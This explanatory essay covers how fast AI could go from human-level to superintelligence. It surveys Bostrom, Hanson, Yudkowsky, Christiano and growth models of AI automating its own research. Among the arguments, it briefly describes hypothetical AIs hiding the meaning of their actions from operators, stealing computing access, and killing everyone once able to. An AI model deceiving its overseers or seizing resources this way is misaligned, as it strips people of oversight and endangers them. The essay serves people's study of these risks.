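# Fast and slow AI takeoff, and how the number and cooperation of research groups affect it

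## What takeoff means and how its speed is measured

AI takeoff is the period between AI that matches human experts and AI that far exceeds them. Estimates of its length range from hours to many decades, and some people expect no takeoff at all. The dispute took its current form in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it publicly. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention enabling others. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years. Part of the disagreement since then has been about definitions, because people who use the same terms choose different start and end points for takeoff.

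### Where the period begins and ends

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that human experts do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all of that work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it is better than humans only at chess. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the speed of takeoff as the time it takes to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. Cotra (2026) calls both terms "very slippery" in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*.

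One reason is that AI systems' abilities do not all improve at the same rate. To replace a person at a job, a system must be passable at every skill the job involves, and by the time its weakest skill reaches that level, others will be far above human. There may therefore never be a time when AI is simply level with humans. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough for all circumstances.

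*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, raises a different difficulty. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect from it, but they have to define it by properties of the system itself. Those properties are only loosely linked to the effects, which also depend on how society uses the system. On this view, nobody can tell whether a system is AGI on the day it is released, only after its effects are known.

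Loose definitions also distort estimates of takeoff. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a weaker form of AGI, which makes their takeoffs look longer. Suppose two forecasters agree about every future event, including the arrival of superintelligence in 2032. If one applies the term AGI to a system due in 2027 and the other to a stronger system due in 2031, they will report takeoffs of five years and one year. Superintelligence is also hard to define, because it is difficult to say how "super" an intelligence must be without naming things it can do. Cotra therefore prefers to measure takeoff by its effects in the world, such as the speed of progress in physical technology.

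### What goes into AI progress

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers and a procedure that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers are set during training. The developer first has the network predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the developer adjusts the numbers so that the model more often makes the kinds of attempt that scored well. After training, the developer can copy the numbers and run as many instances of the model as its chips allow.

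AI progress depends on compute (computing power), researchers and data. AI Impacts distinguishes the compute used to search for a good design, to train a particular system, and to run it afterwards. At an AI company, the search consists largely of experiments, many of them small training runs to test whether an idea works. Researchers use these resources to make software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms, data and training methods that get more capability from the same compute. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy combines compute and the quality of algorithms into one quantity, "effective compute". If a company trains its next model with three times the compute and methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold.

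Companies also use the trained model in their research. An instance with access to the company's code and some of its chips writes the program for an experiment, runs it, reads the result and tries a variation. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, splits this work into two skills, coding and "research taste". Coding determines how fast a project can implement its experiments, and research taste is the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from them. Experiments also need chips, so a lack of compute can hold back a project however many automated programmers it has.

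A better model can therefore help build an even better successor. If that loop is strong enough, it produces an intelligence explosion, a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research.

### Measuring by the calendar

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These classes leave gaps, so a two-week takeoff fits none of them. AI Impacts also points out that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous, so even a duration given in exact months would depend on unclear start and end points.

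Writers have also used the terms more loosely since 2014. Many now call a takeoff fast if it is over within days to months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. In the view that Cotra labels "slow", the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

### Measuring by world output

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead measures takeoff by economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

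World output now doubles about every 25 years, as Astral Codex Ten notes, or a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore includes a period of plainly visible growth, startling by modern standards, before the extreme growth begins. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, similarly describes the early part of a slow takeoff as having growth of perhaps 10 to 30% a year.

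Only the order of the doublings matters here. A four-year doubling followed immediately by a one-year doubling would count as a slow takeoff, even though the two together took only five years.

World output has rarely broken the gradual pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when it doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this test, a fast takeoff would be the first such break in about five thousand years, although estimates of output that far back are very rough.

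World output covers nearly everything AI might do for the economy, and using it doesn't require a definition of intelligence. But output can lag far behind capability. In Yudkowsky's example, as Astral Codex Ten recounts it, AI may be able to drive cars for years before governments allow it on the roads, while a much more dangerous AI would not need such permission. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people could lose the ability to change course before growth picks up at all. This lag seems to be a serious problem if output is used as a warning sign, but less of one if it is used to record how AI changed the world.

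### Measuring by milestones

Davidson's report avoids the lag by looking at what AI could readily do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. It measures takeoff from the point when AI could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could perform 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* puts the estimate at about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

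The AI Futures Project has largely dropped the term AGI in favour of a ladder of narrower milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Also match the top human researcher in research taste, which makes all the project's human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the project's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
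| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The lower milestones each have a practical test. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) place the Automated Coder at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Despite the name, such a system only has to equal the best human in research taste. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think it is likely to arrive in 2027.

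The upper rungs are precise on paper and much harder to check. The AI Futures Project measures the gaps in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population. With *s* for the distance from the median researcher, a Superintelligent AI Researcher satisfies

*s*(AI) − *s*(top human) = 2 × (*s*(top human) − *s*(median human)).

The AI has to be three times as far above the median researcher as the best human is. If the best human is one in a thousand, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the milestone is at about 9.3 standard deviations. No human population contains anyone at that level, so there is nobody to compare the AI with.

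Even when the milestones are defined, people measure takeoff from different ones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that measures AI abilities, uses "takeoff" only for the period from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence and beyond. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) describe the takeoff in their scenario *AI 2027* as starting with the full automation of coding and ending within one year. Measuring from this earlier point makes the same takeoff longer, because it includes the time AI needs to acquire research taste. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI progresses from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, the explosion fizzles out, and superintelligence comes only once more compute is available.

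### One history, several verdicts

The measures can diverge widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose AI matches the best human researchers at the start of 2030 and superintelligence arrives at the start of 2036. The AI-driven part of the economy starts very small and quadruples every year, close to the 2025 growth rate of leading AI companies' revenue according to the AI Futures Project's figures. The rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. The table sets world output at the start of 2032 to 100.

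| Start of year | AI-driven part | Everything else | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 0.25 | 96 | 96 |
| 2032 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 2033 | 4 | 102 | 106 |
| 2034 | 16 | 105 | 121 |
| 2035 | 64 | 108 | 172 |
| 2036 | 256 | 111 | 367 |

World output more than doubles during 2035. It grew by less than 80% over the previous four years, so no four-year doubling came first, and the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. The takeoff lasts six years, which is moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow in today's looser usage. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes the same pattern, in which AI has no major effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it, so a takeoff with slow technological progress is fast when measured by output.

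The same history separates three questions that people often confuse: when takeoff starts, how long it lasts, and how smooth it is. If every step came ten years later, takeoff would start in 2040 but still last six years. If it started in 2030 but all the steps happened within six months, only its duration would change. If it kept its original start and end dates, but AI barely advanced for five years and then made the whole advance in one leap, only its smoothness would change.

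That last property is continuity. A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, and AI Impacts measures its size by how many years of past progress would have produced the same gain. By that measure, computer chess had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. In the invented history, where the AI-driven part quadruples annually, a jump of that size would multiply that part about a thousandfold in one step. A feedback loop in which each advance comes slightly sooner than the last is not strictly a discontinuity, though it might feel much like one to people living through it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such curves "continuous, but fast" and includes the growth of world output over the past 10,000 years among them. Astral Codex Ten compares them to Mount Everest, whose face rises without a break but is very steep.

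The terms are confusing because many writers have said "slow" when they meant "smooth". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff could be the faster one in calendar time. If AI improves without a jump, moderately capable systems are already in use and can speed up research before the strongest ones exist.

The number of research groups matters because a lead in time is worth more when takeoff is short. If progress is even, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival in a six-year takeoff is ahead by a twelfth of the distance from human level to superintelligence. In a six-month takeoff, it would have superintelligence when the rival reached human level. Christiano accordingly described the old dispute as one between a breakthrough inside a small group and an acceleration spread across many actors. The number of groups can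 also affect the speed of takeoff, because rival groups split the chips and researchers between them, copy one another's results, and can hurry or hold back depending on what they expect the others to do.

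## The arguments for a sudden jump and for gradual change

The argument that AI could improve itself at an accelerating pace dates from 1965. The statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the passage and notes that many people have since questioned it.

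Good left out the size of each step. If every machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability more than doubles in eight generations and keeps growing. But if the first successor is 10% better, the next 5% and the one after that 2.5%, capability levels off about 21% above where it began. The first case assumes what the philosopher David Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis", that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The speed of takeoff also depends on the length of a generation. Steady 10% gains produce a fast takeoff if each generation takes an hour and a slow one if it takes a decade.

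### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reduced the problem to a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort each gain requires. Bostrom gave no units for either, so the equation can't produce a forecast. But it separates two things a forecaster has to estimate: how much effort will rise once AI reaches human level, and whether improvement will become harder.

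Bostrom expected effort to rise in two stages, according to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter. Human-level AI would first attract more interest and investment. Later it would reach "crossover", the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. From then on, each gain in intelligence would add to the effort behind the next.

Using one's own product is not enough to reach crossover. In the summary's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of that time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Extra money may not help much either. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the measures of progress in the summary show surprisingly little response.

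Bostrom also gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. Researchers might be missing only one key insight, so that finding it brings a large gain at once. An AI that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb the internet. If it ran on little hardware, its owners could buy far more. Such an unused stock of text or hardware is often called an "overhang". Bostrom concluded that takeoff would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out a slower one.

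The overhang argument depends on someone having left useful resources unused. One commenter on the summary objected that a developer struggling to reach human level would already have given the system all the text and hardware that helped. Another suggested that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, but admitted that the sudden arrival of reading would then need its own explanation. Finding a missing insight could cause a sudden jump in any technology, but this seems to happen rarely on a large scale, and Bostrom's chapter gives no particular reason to expect it in AI.

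### If difficulty rises too

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turned Bostrom's ratio into explicit growth models. Write *I* for intelligence, and let effort be α*I* + β, where α*I* is the system's own contribution and β is that of outside researchers. If recalcitrance stays at a constant *k*,

d*I*/d*t* = (α*I* + β) / *k*

and intelligence grows exponentially. But recalcitrance may also rise with intelligence, for example because researchers find the easy improvements first. If it rises in a straight line, as effort does, then

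d*I*/d*t* = (α₁*I* + β₁) / (α₂*I* + β₂)

and the rate of improvement settles towards the constant α₁/α₂. Intelligence then increases by about the same amount every year, and there is no explosion even after crossover.

A simplified illustration shows how much depends on this. Suppose intelligence starts at 1, the system supplies all the effort, and effort equals intelligence.

| When intelligence doubles, difficulty | After 6 months | After 11 months | After 3 years |
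|---|---|---|---|
| doubles | 1.5 | 1.9 | 4 |
| stays the same | 1.6 | 2.5 | 20 |
| halves | 2 | 12 | no finite value |

In the last row, intelligence becomes infinite after exactly one year. Some physical limit would stop the growth first, so the infinity only shows that the model no longer applies. The three cases are hard to tell apart for the first six months, which makes it hard to settle the matter by watching the early stages.

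Benthall also argued that prediction, an essential skill, has high recalcitrance. In his model, a system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Its calculations can at best be perfectly accurate, and its hardware limits their speed. It can revise its starting assumptions intelligently only by learning from data, which it has to get from the outside world. Rewriting its own code can therefore improve its predictions only up to a limit.

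These limits are real, but Benthall did not show that AI systems are close to them. A system might improve enormously before its calculations were nearly perfect, and it could also acquire chips and run experiments. He accepted that his case was not decisive. His growth model seems more useful, because it makes clear that defenders of an explosion have to show that difficulty rises more slowly than effort. Later models express that comparison as a number that researchers can estimate.

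### One system or a whole economy

Even if effort does grow faster than difficulty, the gains might accumulate inside one AI system or across thousands of companies. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the 2008 debate, which was mainly about this question. Hanson opened it with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using them on one another and to keep the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

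The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team built many of them, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed the key ones.

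Hanson argued that the best competitor gets further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when earlier wins make later ones easier. The lead shrinks when competitors can copy one another, share standards and buy inputs from one another. He thought the pioneers of farming and industry dominated less completely than the first successful form of life did, mainly because information had become easier to copy. He later added, as Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded, that an innovation usually applies only within a narrow industry, so even a dramatic one does not let a company overtake the whole economy. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he complained that Bostrom's book hardly mentioned this problem.

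Hanson's alternative was still fast by ordinary standards. He expected that an economy with AI would eventually take between a month and a year to double. But he doubted there would be a "local" explosion, in which one AI and a small team start with tiny resources by world standards and find a big innovation in the AI's design. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage on this from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*.

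Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had never improved Engelbart's brain. Throughout history, people have invented better methods and machines, but their brains have stayed the same. An AI able to redesign itself could also improve the mind that does the inventing, so past growth rates would be a poor guide to its progress. In an example of his that Astral Codex Ten repeats, engineers long took about 18 months to double the number of transistors on a chip, but minds that ran a million times faster would hardly need that long for the next doubling.

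Hanson used the historical record to test whether changes to the process of invention matter most. If they do, they should coincide with the largest accelerations in growth. But the arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by similar factors, and he thought it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. He added that a system may be able to change its own design without knowing which changes would help. This last objection seems strong. An AI with access to its own code can experiment, but each experiment can still fail or use a lot of resources.

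### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to define the disagreement more precisely, and he began with a nuclear reactor. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first artificial self-sustaining fission reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. Whether such a reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold.

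The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same rise would have taken less than two seconds. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on both how long each round takes and how much it returns. Yudkowsky added that he was using a simple process to introduce a complicated one, not arguing that intelligence resembles uranium.

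He then described what different returns on intelligence would mean. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic, so an AI that puts in a million units of work might gain six, and adding those six to the next million gains it practically nothing more. In an "intelligence combustion", which he attributed to Hanson without Hanson's confirmation, *k* is just above 1. AI takes over a growing share of the world's intellectual work and growth speeds up, but no single system matters much. In an "intelligence explosion", one system can reinvest its gains almost immediately, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing access to existing computers.

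His main evidence against the fizzle was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvement did not become exponentially harder along the way. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified", but it is evidence against steeply diminishing returns up to the human level. The fossil record cannot show how hard it is to improve beyond that level.

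In his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky also argued that a moderate takeoff is unlikely because returns would have to diminish at just the right rate to avoid both a fizzle and an explosion. A reader questioned how he could call any particular course unlikely when he had written in the same post that no mathematics could predict the course of such a takeoff.

### Christiano's case and Yudkowsky's reply

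In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano agreed that AI would eventually produce explosive growth but disagreed about the years before that. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would change the world almost as much. Competition gives developers a reason to build the weaker AI. If a company could profit from training an AI able to take over the world, somebody could have profited six months earlier by spending half as much on one that merely transformed it.

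He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, expecting AI that is mediocre at it before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the point at length. Christiano gave the example of a stage at which people working with AI make progress on AI twice as fast as people could alone. The next doubling of speed might take another six months, and the one after that three. He also spoke of doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. If the intervals keep halving, all the later doublings fit into two years, so a takeoff can be gradual in Christiano's sense and still end very abruptly.

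Christiano rejected a leap from ordinary progress to an explosion within a day. He argued that if one system could explode in a day, an earlier system could have done so in a month, and the earlier one would have exploded first. By the same reasoning, he expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they are. At that point, it might take about a year to double in capability, rather than ten seconds.

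Yudkowsky argued that the weaker versions that come first need not matter. An hour before Fermi's pile became self-sustaining, for example, it was almost self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. He also said that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Smooth progress in AI can also have abrupt effects because of how the world responds to it. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. A slightly better AI, certain that it could hide everything, would take the actions the first one avoided. Regulation also keeps new abilities out of the economy for years, as in his example of self-driving cars, so Yudkowsky expected world output to grow at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

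His sharpest objection was that a small change in feedback can make an enormous difference. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with *k* = 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold, while one with *k* = 0.999 has practically died out. So great self-improvement may come five days after mediocre self-improvement rather than five years.

It is doubtful that AI research has a threshold of this kind. Astral Codex Ten points out that research has no equivalent of losing neutrons, because each discovery remains available for the next one. Human researchers make progress without becoming any smarter, so the important question is whether each discovery takes more or less time than the last, and that can change gradually. The human work needed per discovery can also shrink gradually, until removing the last thousandth of an hour makes hardly any difference. A sudden jump would require a long period in which better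 AI adds almost nothing to research, followed by a point at which it adds a great deal. That is possible, but Yudkowsky's reactor example gives no reason to think it likely.

### Evolution and past inventions

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent for a sudden jump is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, but only humans build spacecraft. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, so he concluded that a small change in design can open up a very wide range of abilities. In his 2008 post *Cascades Cycles Insight*, he described human evolution as a cascade of improvements, each making the next more likely, and wrote that this cascade never started in chimpanzees.

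Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. AI companies are looking for useful abilities, so they should find such changes early. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales will leap once it sets one up, but few companies that care about profit would make that mistake.

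Yudkowsky found it very plausible that general ability would appear earlier in AI than in evolution, and in a weaker form, but he did not accept that years of smooth economic growth would follow. The human case shows that a jump in general ability is possible, but it is little evidence of when companies deliberately looking for such ability would find it, or how weak the first version would be. The timescale of human evolution also counts against Christiano's view. Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution, and the same fraction of the history of AI is about one year.

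Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree more usefully about past inventions. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the best human Go players. He said it contained little that was new in AI but broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano thought the jump was equal to only a few years of progress and attributed it to spending. Earlier Go programs were often written by a single programmer, so a large laboratory could easily pull ahead. He expected that by the time AI is close to transforming the world, trillions of dollars will have been invested in it and the easy gains will be gone.

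This makes his forecast conditional on investment growing fairly steadily. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world went from $100 billion in total research spending to $1 trillion in a single year. This condition is more informative than another historical comparison, because both men could find inventions that supported their views. Ships and chess programs mostly improved gradually, while nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers' aeroplane crossed a threshold.

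### How the arguments have fared

AI development since 2021 has weakened Bostrom's reasons for expecting low difficulty. Developers trained their models on enormous amounts of text long before those models matched human experts, and they now use so much hardware that a shortage of chips limits their experiments. They had therefore used up most of the unused text and hardware he had in mind before reaching human level. A key insight may still be missing, since nobody can check for an undiscovered one.

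Hanson's record is mixed. He expected scans of human brains to run on computers before other AI reached human level, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. The evidence has also gone against his belief that innovations stay within narrow fields. In July 2025 OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the company used an experimental language model that it had not built just for this task. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language under contest time limits, without tools or internet access. But Google also reached gold that year, which fits Hanson's expectation that rivals stay close together.

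The Olympiad also settled the one concrete bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, which Christiano lost. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano wrote in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because progress would then seem to depend more on engineering effort and less on smooth scaling. He also warned that the result would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated proof. The loss is stronger evidence that he underestimated AI in mathematics than that a sudden jump is coming.

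Progress towards self-improvement has so far been gradual, as Christiano expected. He predicted in 2021 that AI would automate AI research gradually, whereas Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of that research sounded like something from after the end of the world. Companies now use models to write code and run experiments while people still direct much of the work, so the stage in which AI is mediocre at research has lasted years rather than days. Christiano did underestimate revenue. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, might earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double annually. The revenue of leading AI companies roughly quadrupled in 2025, although it grew out of earlier products.

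Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump is stronger for abilities than for revenue. Language models improved steadily at predicting text, but researchers could not tell from that measure when a model would become useful. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, stayed close to the earlier trend in prediction, yet many people were surprised by what it could do. Christiano replied that he would forecast gradual change in any measure Yudkowsky chose, including jobs and income. That is a fair challenge, but it does not help with a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to measure.

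Evidence from the years before crossover cannot test either side's central claim. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until very near the end, so a period of ordinary growth hardly counts against him. That period does count against the idea that a small team with an obscure prototype will take an unprepared industry by surprise, because the industry is now huge and is looking for such a system. Christiano's four-year doubling of world output has not happened. Both men could still be partly right if AI improves research gradually for years and then, once it supplies most of the research effort, improves itself faster than the effects can show up in the economy.

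## How AI that does AI research could speed itself up

Bostrom's ratio and Benthall's growth models left open the main question of whether the effort going into AI grows faster than the difficulty of improving it. Economists already had an equation for comparing the two in research generally, and since 2025 several researchers have applied it to AI that does AI research. The answer depends on two numbers, which measure how well researchers work in parallel and how quickly good ideas run out.

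### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company has a model that can do all the work of its human researchers. It runs as many copies as its chips allow and has them improve AI software. The copies find a way to halve the compute each one needs, so the same chips now run twice as many, and the larger workforce looks for the next improvement. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating like this on a fixed stock of hardware.

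The AI workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers that the leading AI companies employ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the AI workforce from tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and models used about 500,000 per research task, working for up to eight hours on each. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the daily output of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way.

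This assumes that an AI as good as an expert costs about as much to run as today's models. Eth and Davidson also considered a less favourable start, in which the AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expected this stage to last months or a few years, because running costs are falling quickly.

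A large workforce makes research fast but doesn't by itself make it accelerate. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which research consists of writing papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two AIs. If every doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If every doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months, and any number of doublings fits within eight months. Improvements become harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime.

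### The growth equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces new technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives its central equation, in which the sign ^ means "to the power of":

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

For AI research, *A* is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given quantity of compute can do. *L* is research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is.

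The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only about 1.5, because some researchers repeat one another's work or have to wait for one another.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.4 and a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls by about 24% every time efficiency doubles. In Jones's model, technology therefore keeps growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

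When AI does all the research, better technology itself supplies more researchers. Research labour is then the compute available for it, *C*, multiplied by how much work each unit of compute can do:

*L* = *C* × *A*

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

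If compute is fixed, only the last term changes. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with efficiency, so each improvement speeds up the next. If the two are equal, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate. If β is greater, efficiency keeps growing, but its growth rate falls.

Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. When research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from human research, before AI takes over the work.

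Eth and Davidson, like Chan and colleagues, use *r* for the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both quantities are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but their values can differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

### How fast it accelerates

The table gives an invented example in which AI does all the research, compute is fixed, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

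| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 46 months |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 52 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 81 months |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. The fifth doubling takes about 7 months if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, or about 21 months if the two values are swapped.

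The top two rows have the same *r*, but efficiency accelerates more slowly in the second. This is because *r* determines whether progress speeds up, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly it does. The effect matters more as the process continues. If nothing interfered, efficiency would double infinitely many times in just under eight years in the top row, and in about fifteen years in the second.

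Ord shows that this infinity depends on the choice of equation. If the rate of improvement were proportional to *A* × log *A*, growth would keep accelerating but never become infinite. He finds this form plausible if each AI researcher's output rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, for example because they learn a little from one another.

In practice, the returns must fall as software approaches the limit of what the hardware allows. Eth and Davidson doubted that this limit lies just above human level. They estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. AI training could therefore become about a hundred times as efficient before it matched human learning, although estimates of what the brain computes are very uncertain.

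The starting pace can matter as much as *r*, so a fizzle could begin with a year of very fast progress. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, full automation cuts the first doubling time to one month. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in just under a year. With an *r* of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Both calculations ignore duplicated effort, which would bring the cases closer together.

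### Estimates from past research

No company has automated all of its AI research, so nobody can yet measure *r* under those conditions. The estimates instead come from comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew.

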